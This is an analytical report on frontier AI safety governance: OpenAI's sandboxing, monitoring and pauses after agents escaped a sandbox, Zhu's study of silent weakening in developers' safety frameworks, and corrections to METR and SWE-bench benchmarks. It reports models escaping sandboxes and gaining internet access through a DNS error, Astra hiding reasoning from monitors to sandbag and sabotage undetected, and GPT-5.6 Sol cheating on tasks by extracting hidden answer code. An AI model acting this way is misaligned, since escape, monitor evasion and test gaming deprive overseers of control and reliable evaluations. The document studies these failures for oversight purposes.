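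Meanwhile, OpenAI wrote general requirements. Workloads that run code written by a model need stronger sandboxes, and a break-in at one point must not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. The strictest level applied to Astra and all other cyber-related work. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that "people are unable to proceed with their workloads" until they meet the requirements.

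This combines narrow and wide decisions quite well. Because the requirements are wide, a research team can know in advance what it has to build, and each workload can be approved once it meets them, without waiting for all the others. The arrangement also gave each team a reason to fix its own environment quickly.

In the new monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a short piece of text). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI applied the system to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as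 capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring costs roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference is the running of a model, as opposed to training it. An evaluation that takes 1,000 hours of chip time would need about 200 more for monitoring. If the total budget is fixed, the amount of monitored work falls to

1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83%

of what it would otherwise be. A company in a close race would notice a cost like this, which may help explain why OpenAI had not monitored everything before. It is still small beside the cost of stopping altogether, as OpenAI did several times.

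| Pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Until OpenAI cleared each workload |
| Summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Summer 2026 | The largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| From 7 August | Astra activities below the new security standard | Until each met the standard |
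| After 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days |

The last pause came after the new isolation failed. A model in training used a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to get limited internet access. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, gives the length of the pause and describes a "Control Room" that OpenAI has built for emergencies, which can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

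September's incident is better evidence that monitoring works than OpenAI's replay of the July breach, because in September the monitors caught something nobody had planned for. In the replay, the new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI already knew what had happened in July when it built the system.

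### Releasing a Critical model

Astra went on general release on 3 September, two days after OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI at first limited the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to expand access later through Daybreak, its programme for security professionals.

OpenAI argued that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the framework's test for release. On a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker can try many times, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers and on monitoring suspicious accounts.

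To test whether Astra would misbehave on its own, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the July evaluation and planted "honeypots", tempting targets outside the assigned task. Astra went after them in none of the tests, compared with 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a result that makes it harder to interpret. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written chain of thought, which monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke fewer restrictions overall. Even so, monitoring the chain of thought is one of the main safeguards for a Critical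 model, and it had become less reliable with Astra, the first model that needed it.

OpenAI was open about this weakness, which it could have left to the longer system card. But outsiders had no published Critical standard to compare the evidence with. They could see that Astra refused more often than its predecessor, but they couldn't tell what refusal rate or loss of monitorability would have stopped the release.

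### The missing revision

On August 18, OpenAI accepted that version 2 was no longer adequate, writing that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to expand the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes this as a rewrite already in progress and notes that most of the document dates from 2023.

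OpenAI seems not to have published a revised framework by early December. On 10 November, there was none on its *Safety* page, which lists its posts on the subject. The company has published some of what a revision might contain. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation for every frontier reinforcement learning run and mentioned that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the practice.

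The fullest account so far is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Research models train without live internet access. At that stage, when OpenAI knows less about a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. It relies more on alignment once the model has wider access. The post also says OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

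This is a structural change. In version 2, a High or Critical rating determined most of the safeguards. Now every frontier model has some protection from the start, and its safeguards depend on the stage it has reached as well as its rating. That addresses the gap behind the July breach. But a blog post is a weaker commitment than the framework. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations, whereas version 2 gives that group defined duties for every covered deployment. It is also unclear which OpenAI would follow if the two conflicted, which matters more now that California law requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

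Outsiders have started to examine what OpenAI does. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four independent organisations will have access to its internal systems, and that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on its largest reinforcement learning run. In the same week in November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Neither the evaluators nor a court can easily judge whether OpenAI's Critical safeguards are sufficient while there is no standard for them.

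### Speed and lost preparation time

The case for this approach is that OpenAI acted quickly and learned as it went. It announced its doubts about Astra within a day of reaching them, and about three and a half weeks later it had confirmed the rating, built new safeguards and tested them. If it had specified its Critical safeguards in April 2025, it might have chosen badly. Its High safeguards from that time left evaluations exposed, and there is little reason to think a list for Critical would have been better. OpenAI learned from the July breach where monitoring was missing, and it could apply this to Astra without first amending a long document.

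The simple instruction to halt was also useful, even though OpenAI did not follow it exactly. It made delay the default for a Critical model, so OpenAI had to explain why work could continue. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development, which it says came at great cost.

But OpenAI had more chances to prepare after April 2025. It warned in November 2025 that High was close and treated a model as High in February 2026. In the six months between then and the Astra finding in August, it could have drafted Critical safeguards with some idea of what the models could do. It had also promised to review the framework at least once a year. It had not published a new version by the end of April 2026, and in May, in a post about its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) described the existing framework as the foundation of its approach.

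Much of what OpenAI adopted that summer did not depend on any detail of Astra. OpenAI could have decided without a new model that evaluations with tools require monitoring, that one failure shouldn't open a path to the internet, and that staff should pause a run when they can't explain an alert. These measures addressed a risk that OpenAI had described in its framework in 2025. Waiting was reasonable for questions such as how well Astra would resist misuse, but much less reasonable for these measures.

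The delay also meant that OpenAI decided how much protection was enough when a finished model was nearly ready to sell. People who set a standard earlier don't yet know which product it will hold back. The timing makes OpenAI's assurance harder to trust, though it doesn't show that OpenAI set the standard too low. The assurance is harder still to trust because OpenAI also specified the safeguards, tested them and approved the release.

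OpenAI's latest proposal would settle more in advance. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could move as safety techniques improve. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which is sensible after the results with Astra.

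The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has left open who would enforce the limits. Even so, requiring laboratories to demonstrate safeguards before a model passes the limit would reverse the order of events in 2026, when OpenAI worked out its Critical safeguards after it had a model that might need them.

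## What changed between versions: a count across developers

Anthropic has called fairly large amendments "minor", and OpenAI once used a system card to settle the meaning of a disputed clause. Two companies are too few to show whether developers usually revise their frameworks this way. In *Silent Revision*, a preprint from the Oxford Internet Institute, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks one commitment at a time and checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the developer's own account of the revision.

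### How Zhu counted changes

The study covers every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, and the changelogs, announcements and marked-up texts that came with them. Five of the developers have published only one version. The other seven account for nineteen pairs of consecutive versions, twelve of which Zhu traced in full.

In this study, a commitment is any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether it uses "must", "intend to" or only "may". Zhu traced 710 of them. A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what a given test result leads to. Rewording with the same force doesn't count. Zhu also recorded whether each material change strengthened, weakened or removed a commitment, moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations,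 or added a new one. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

Zhu then compared each change with the developer's account of it. Meta, for example, used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and now allows release with mitigations. Meta disclosed this in its changelog, so Zhu counts the change as announced. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. In its changelog it wrote only that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which identifies the commitment but not whether the discussions became more or less frequent. Zhu calls this partially announced. A change is silent if the developer's account doesn't identify it at all. In 2023, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments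 to examine its models. Version 2 has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the difference.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. On the strict reading, a partial announcement counts as silence:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

On the lenient reading, only complete silence counts:

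lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

When Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, it made 27 material changes. It announced 14, partially announced 10 and left out 3. The strict rate is therefore

(3 + 10) ÷ 27 ≈ 48%,

and the lenient rate is

3 ÷ 27 ≈ 11%.

### What developers left out

The table shows the eight revisions for which the developer published an account and Zhu calculated a rate. "Weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or relocated.

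| Revision | Material changes | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
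| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 187 | 54 | 151 | 64% | 30% |

Of the 392 material changes, 252 were silent on the strict reading and 118 on the lenient one. The 134 that were silent only on the strict reading were partially announced, meaning that the developer named a kind of commitment but didn't say what had happened to it. Partial announcements were slightly more common than complete silence.

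These rates leave out Elon Musk's company xAI, the least open developer. It made 88 material changes in four revisions, and Zhu found no account of any of them. If those 88 changes count as silent, the strict rate rises to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

The rates also give every change the same weight. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite was more than 14,000 words long and explained at length why the company had dropped its promise to pause, which was the most important change. On the strict reading, 58 of the 86 changes were still silent, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A reader of the account would have understood the main point of the rewrite but missed many details, and a rate of 67% doesn't distinguish that from hiding the main point.

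Zhu counted 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, and 230 of them (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This is good evidence that developers who change an existing commitment usually loosen it, but it doesn't establish that frameworks as a whole now require less, because it excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. With additions included, the share falls to about 48%. That figure is also imperfect, since a new commitment can be trivial and a third of the additions came from Meta alone.

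Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings on the strict reading (70% against 52%), but on the lenient reading the gap nearly disappears (33% against 30%). Developers mentioned the two about equally often, but were less likely to make clear that a weakening was a weakening. Zhu thinks this fits a sociological theory that organisations display their commitments to outsiders and are quieter about loosening them, but doesn't claim that anyone intended it. A more mundane explanation is that a new safeguard makes an obvious changelog item, whereas a loosening is often scattered over several small rewordings that the drafters sum up as a theme. Either way, someone who reads only the changelogs gets too favourable a picture.

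### How far to trust the coding

Claude, Anthropic's model, proposed codes for all 710 commitments. Zhu checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. Zhu then ran the model three more times and re-examined the 249 commitments on which any run disagreed. This and a further review cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate evidently depends heavily on how generously someone reads a changelog.

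Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty changes. Their agreement with Zhu's codes on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the customary minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement on the direction of change was 0.92. The coding behind the 75% is therefore more reliable than that behind the silence rates, although the 75% still has the problem with additions.

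Zhu, the sole author, wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test, and no other person coded anything independently. The models all belong to one family, so they may share the same misreadings, and the company that makes them is one of those in the study. Zhu names the lack of an independent human coder as the most serious limitation and has released the materials so that someone else can do that coding.

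Eight revisions is also a very small sample. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings appears in seven of them, but in four of those seven it is based on four or fewer strengthenings. The gap is statistically significant (*p* = 0.022) in a test that treats every change as independent, but changes in the same revision share a changelog and its authors, so the test overstates the evidence.

### Google DeepMind's last two revisions

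Google DeepMind mostly weakened its existing commitments in one revision and mostly strengthened them in the next. The first of these revisions changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, from February 2025, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires that the model "has been used" in this way and that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

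Losing the dates matters more than losing the "2x", the most visible omission, because the "2x" was only an example and Zhu's own rules treat examples as illustrative. Suppose the pace of progress was 1 from 2020 to 2024, rose to 1.5 in 2025 because of extra computing power, and then reached 2.1 with AI's help. The pace has more than doubled against the old baseline of 2020 to 2024. But if "historical rates" can include 2025, an assessor could compare 2.1 with 1.5 and find a rise of only 40%.

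Deleting "can" may matter most. Under version 2.0, a model qualified if it was able to cause such an acceleration, even if nobody had used it that way. Version 3.0 requires the acceleration to have already happened, so any advance warning must come from the framework's separate "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that is getting close.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, that the company had "sharpened" its threshold definitions. Zhu codes this as a partial announcement, which seems generous, because "sharpened" suggests that the definitions became more precise, and this definition became less precise.

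The same revision loosened other promises. Google DeepMind had written that it would update a safety case after further testing, and now wrote that it "may" do so if necessary. It replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to consider whether rivals had released similar models with weaker safeguards, the reasoning that leads to risk creep. The revision tightened the framework in two places, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that accelerate research. The announcement explained both additions clearly, but on the strict reading, all 17 weakenings were silent.

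Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is mostly an improvement on version 3.0. It introduced Tracked Capability Levels for models that could do significant but not severe harm. For models past its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds, it raised the recommended security to cover insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Version 3.0 had described its approach to misalignment as "illustrative only", but version 3.1 made one of the two misalignment levels a tracked level with periodic risk assessments. Google DeepMind also published a list of six changes, whereas version 3.0 had given only the dates of earlier versions.

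A comparison of the two texts still turns up looser passages that the list doesn't identify:

- Version 3.0 promised that the framework would be "updated" at least once a year. Version 3.1 promises that it will be "reviewed".
- If a model sets off an alert but its abilities are still far from the threshold and the risk is acceptable, version 3.1 lets the company respond by moving the alert.
- The other misalignment level has gone. It described models that might undermine human control even while people monitored their written reasoning. Version 3.0 had offered only future research as a response, so no safeguard was lost, but OpenAI's tests of Astra soon made the problem look less distant.

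The threshold for accelerating research kept its version 3.0 wording, so someone who compares only the latest two versions will find no change and may never learn that the definition used to contain dates and a number.

An announced change can also add very little. One of the six items on the list is a description of the company's governance structure, but the new section is one short paragraph that names no committee or officer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, describes the revision as an improvement overall but calls this section thin.

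### An assessment from 2025

Nine months before Zhu's preprint, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the highest score any developer received on each criterion would have scored 54% overall.

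A developer can weaken its promises and still have the strongest framework in the industry, because these scores measure how much a framework contained at one moment, not how it changed, which is what Zhu counted. Zhu agrees with Stelling and colleagues that outsiders struggle to tell sensible adaptation from retreat. The two studies are not fully independent, however, because Zhu used some of Stelling and colleagues' cases, including Google DeepMind's "2x", as examples to guide the coding. Stelling and colleagues also itemised changes for only two developers.

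Stelling and colleagues also report that every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Weakening is therefore hard to judge, because outsiders have little to measure a looser threshold against.

### What the law makes developers explain

California and the European Union both regulate revisions. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of Senate Bill 53, requires a large developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year. Google DeepMind's new wording is similar. After a "material modification", which the law doesn't define, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. According to Zhu, companies that sign the EU's code of practice must assess their framework at least every twelve months. They must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with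 a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

Zhu argues that these duties require the wrong thing, because a developer can justify a revision without listing what it revised. Microsoft's changelog entry, for example, gives regulatory obligations as the reason but omits that reviews would become half as frequent.

The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions that developers completed before the California law took effect in January 2026, and 67% for the five completed afterward. The difference is weak evidence about the law's effect because the two groups contain different companies. There was also little reason to expect that requiring developers to give reasons would lead them to produce fuller lists.

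A bigger gap may be that developers choose which document the law applies to. OpenAI designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, as its framework under the California law, and its better-known Preparedness Framework is a separate document. The newer document covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risks that OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. Anthropic has a similar compliance document with a changelog covering four versions, but it has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them. The duty to justify changes may therefore apply mainly to documents that few people read, while the frameworks that outsiders usually cite can change without a required justification.

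Enforcement is uncertain too. Between December 2025 and June 2026, xAI made 44 material changes to its framework. One replaced a numerical limit (a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK test) with a general statement about risk criteria. Zhu found no published account of the revision, although the California duty was already in force. That doesn't prove a breach, because the law applies to modifications of the framework as a whole and doesn't define "material".

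Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change to a commitment, and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. A redline, a copy of the document with every insertion and deletion marked, would satisfy this requirement.

The proposal would take little work, because the people who redraft a framework have both versions in front of them. But developers would still decide which changes are material and whether each one strengthens or weakens the framework. Anthropic would presumably have listed its April 2026 threshold change as a clarification. A redline shows every change, so it removes the first judgement but not the second. Zhu also recognises that a company could bury an important deletion among hundreds of trivial edits.

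Listing every material change would also give developers a reason to avoid precise promises, because each weakening would be conspicuous and vague promises rarely need amending. The list still seems worth having, because critics could prove it wrong by finding one material change that is missing. When a changelog describes only themes, they can call it incomplete but can't easily show that it is wrong. The list would work best alongside a redline and permanent access to every earlier version.

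### Are small amendments easier to audit?

Zhu traced one small revision that came with a redline, Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1. Anthropic left 56 commitments as they were, weakened four and added one. The redline contained 15 marked passages, six of them editorial, so a reader could work through it in one sitting. It showed all five material changes. A reader who relied only on the two prose accounts would have missed one of these changes and learned only the general subject of another.

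The February rewrite was far harder to follow. Anthropic materially changed 60 of 69 existing commitments (87%) and added 26. It didn't publish a redline, which would have marked most of the document. A table matching each old commitment with its replacement would be more useful than a redline for a revision on that scale.

Small amendments take less effort to check, but the data don't show that developers describe them more fully. Microsoft's revision, the smallest of the eight in the table, has the highest strict rate, and the rank correlation between the number of changes and the strict rate is about −0.4, but with only eight revisions this could easily be chance. The rate was somewhat more strongly associated with the number of separate items in the developer's account (−0.58) and only weakly with the account's length in words (−0.24). Google DeepMind's account, with six items in 358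 words, had a higher strict rate than Anthropic's, which ran to 14,000 words.

The data also can't show whether a revision is easy to follow because it is small or because of how the developer documented it. Anthropic published redlines for all its small revisions since May 2025 but none for the rewrite, so its amendments may be easy to follow because of the redlines rather than their size. Version 2.1 of its policy would be a useful test because it was a modest revision with an itemised list and no redline, but Zhu didn't trace it.

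Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without giving it a new version label. Most of the differences were typographical or otherwise immaterial, but two in Meta's framework, from March 2025, were material. Meta narrowed the scope so that it no longer covered models that merely match the most capable ones, and it changed the condition for withholding a model. These changes were easier to miss than Anthropic's rewrite, because someone who had downloaded Meta's framework in February would have had no reason to download it again.

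To learn how Anthropic's July 2026 policy differs from February's, a reader also has to combine four redlines, and a clause may have changed more than once. Zhu notes that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every earlier silent change as the new baseline. Developers could prevent this by publishing, with each amendment, a comparison with one fixed earlier version as well as with the previous one.

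## Tests corrected while models outgrew them

A safety standard can change without anyone editing its text. When researchers correct an evaluation, the same model can end up on the other side of a capability threshold. Zhu's count could not include such changes because Zhu compared only the wording of frameworks.

METR has publicly recorded its corrections to one influential test, the time horizon. The test measures the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. METR used the test in June 2026 when judging whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

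### From human working time to a score

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, then uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher usually estimates its length. Each AI agent tries every task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.

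METR then fits a curve to each model's results. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a note from March. Slightly rearranged, it gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Software finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's record, giving less weight to each task from a large group of similar ones. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is 1 + 1, so the chance of success is one half.

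Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for the 50% horizon and 1.5 hours for the 80% horizon. Those figures imply that *β* is two thirds, because (1.5/12)<sup>2/3</sup> is a quarter and

1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 80%.

On the same curve, such a model would succeed on 20% of tasks that take a person 96 hours. That prediction is untested, since METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours at the time.

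The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long a model can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster. That person is more like a freelancer new to the project than an employee who knows it well. One of the measure's inventors warned in a note on its limits (METR, 2026) that people overstate the precision of the results.

### A new set of tasks, then a corrected formula

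In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description or the human completion time of 53 others (METR, 2026). Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

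The new suite moved older models down and newer ones up.

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If a framework had set a threshold at three hours, correcting the test suite would have moved GPT-5 from below it to above it, although the model had not changed. The new estimate was still inside the original confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes. The original suite therefore could not have reliably shown which side of the threshold GPT-5 was on, and the correction only made this obvious.

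METR also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new horizon measures something slightly different. It decided that the better suite justified the change. That is sensible for a research group tracking a trend, but if a company had set a threshold in hours, METR would have changed what that threshold meant.

The March correction removed a penalty on steep curves from the formula in METR's software. The penalty had made every curve a little too flat. The strongest models succeed on most of the tasks in the suite, so their 50% point lies near the suite's upper end, and flattening the curve pushes that point further out. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell about 17%, from about 14.5 hours (the value METR first reported, according to Metavert) to 11 hours 59 minutes.

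Suppose that Alder, the invented model from earlier sections, had the same results as Opus 4.6, and that its developer required stronger safeguards at 13 hours. Alder would have needed them in February but not in March. Whether the developer should remove them depends on how it chose 13 hours. If it based the threshold on what models with that score could do, the threshold reflects METR's inflated measurements and should come down to a little under 11 hours, which Alder would still exceed. If it instead worked out that a particular kind of attack takes an expert 13 hours, the threshold should stay where it is, and Alder is below it. A developer that hasn't recorded its reasoning can't tell which case applies.

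### How much the score depends on other choices

In the same note, METR also tested choices that could reasonably have gone another way. In one test, it altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered model was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. Without them, the curve could drop more steeply, and there were too few long tasks to constrain its far end.

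A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. METR has made about 15% of the suite public, and leaving those tasks out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of machine learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop is due to noise from the suite's small size.

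The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks that appear longest are therefore probably somewhat shorter than estimated, and correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined a bias in the opposite direction. METR's averages exclude people who failed a task, who would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for those failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A developer therefore can't allow for measurement error just by shifting its threshold in one direction.

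The growth trend is more stable than any single score, since doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The trend is useful for planning, but a threshold applies to one model at a time.

Equal jumps on the scale also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A company that set an early warning at 5 minutes and a threshold at 25 would have had far less notice than it would expect from a fivefold gap.

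Fithian and ErnestScribbler could check these points because METR publishes its data and code. METR also listed old and new values side by side in January and logged the March mistake on its results page. Few of the framework revisions in Zhu's study were as easy to check.

### Where the tasks run out

After both repairs, the suite still had little capacity to measure stronger models. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so a single lucky or unlucky result on one of them can change a strong model's score substantially. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the new suite as "nearly saturated". On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

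In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. The model exploited bugs or used methods the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different results depending on how it treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
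|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks.

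The right treatment also depends on which threshold the company is assessing. Extracting the answer to an AI research task shows little about whether the model could have done the research, but finding a way into the scoring system is some evidence of cybersecurity ability. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach a few weeks later.

Cheating had affected earlier scores, though apparently less. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item (Smith), gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard method and 13 hours if cheating counts. If those figures are right, the choice of method more than doubled GPT-5.4's score and multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's by over 20.

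METR did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was probably right, but the trend is weak support for it, because an evaluation is supposed to catch a model that departs from the trend, and it can't if the assessor assumes the trend holds. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

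METR released another update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes some tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful.

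Longer tasks make it possible to measure stronger models, but the human completion times for them are less certain. Having three people complete a 100-hour task would take 300 hours of skilled work, and some of them might fail. Even in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. A suite made mostly of such tasks can distinguish between strong models, but the models' scores in hours depend largely on expert opinion.

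### SWE-bench and its replacements

SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, went through a similar series of repairs. Each problem comes from a real fault or request in an open-source software project. The model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. Some of the original problems were unclear or had unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human developers had screened.

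The screening missed many faulty tests. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those audited (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. The proportion is probably lower among the other 362, because models usually passed them.

Faulty problems in a test are easy to overlook while models are weak. Suppose a test has 100 problems, 16 of which reject every correct answer. A model that can solve a quarter of the sound problems fails 79 in all, and only 16 of those failures come from faulty problems. A model that can solve 95% of the sound problems fails about 20, and the same 16 faulty problems account for most of them. This is a reason to audit a test again when scores get high, even if it was carefully screened at the start.

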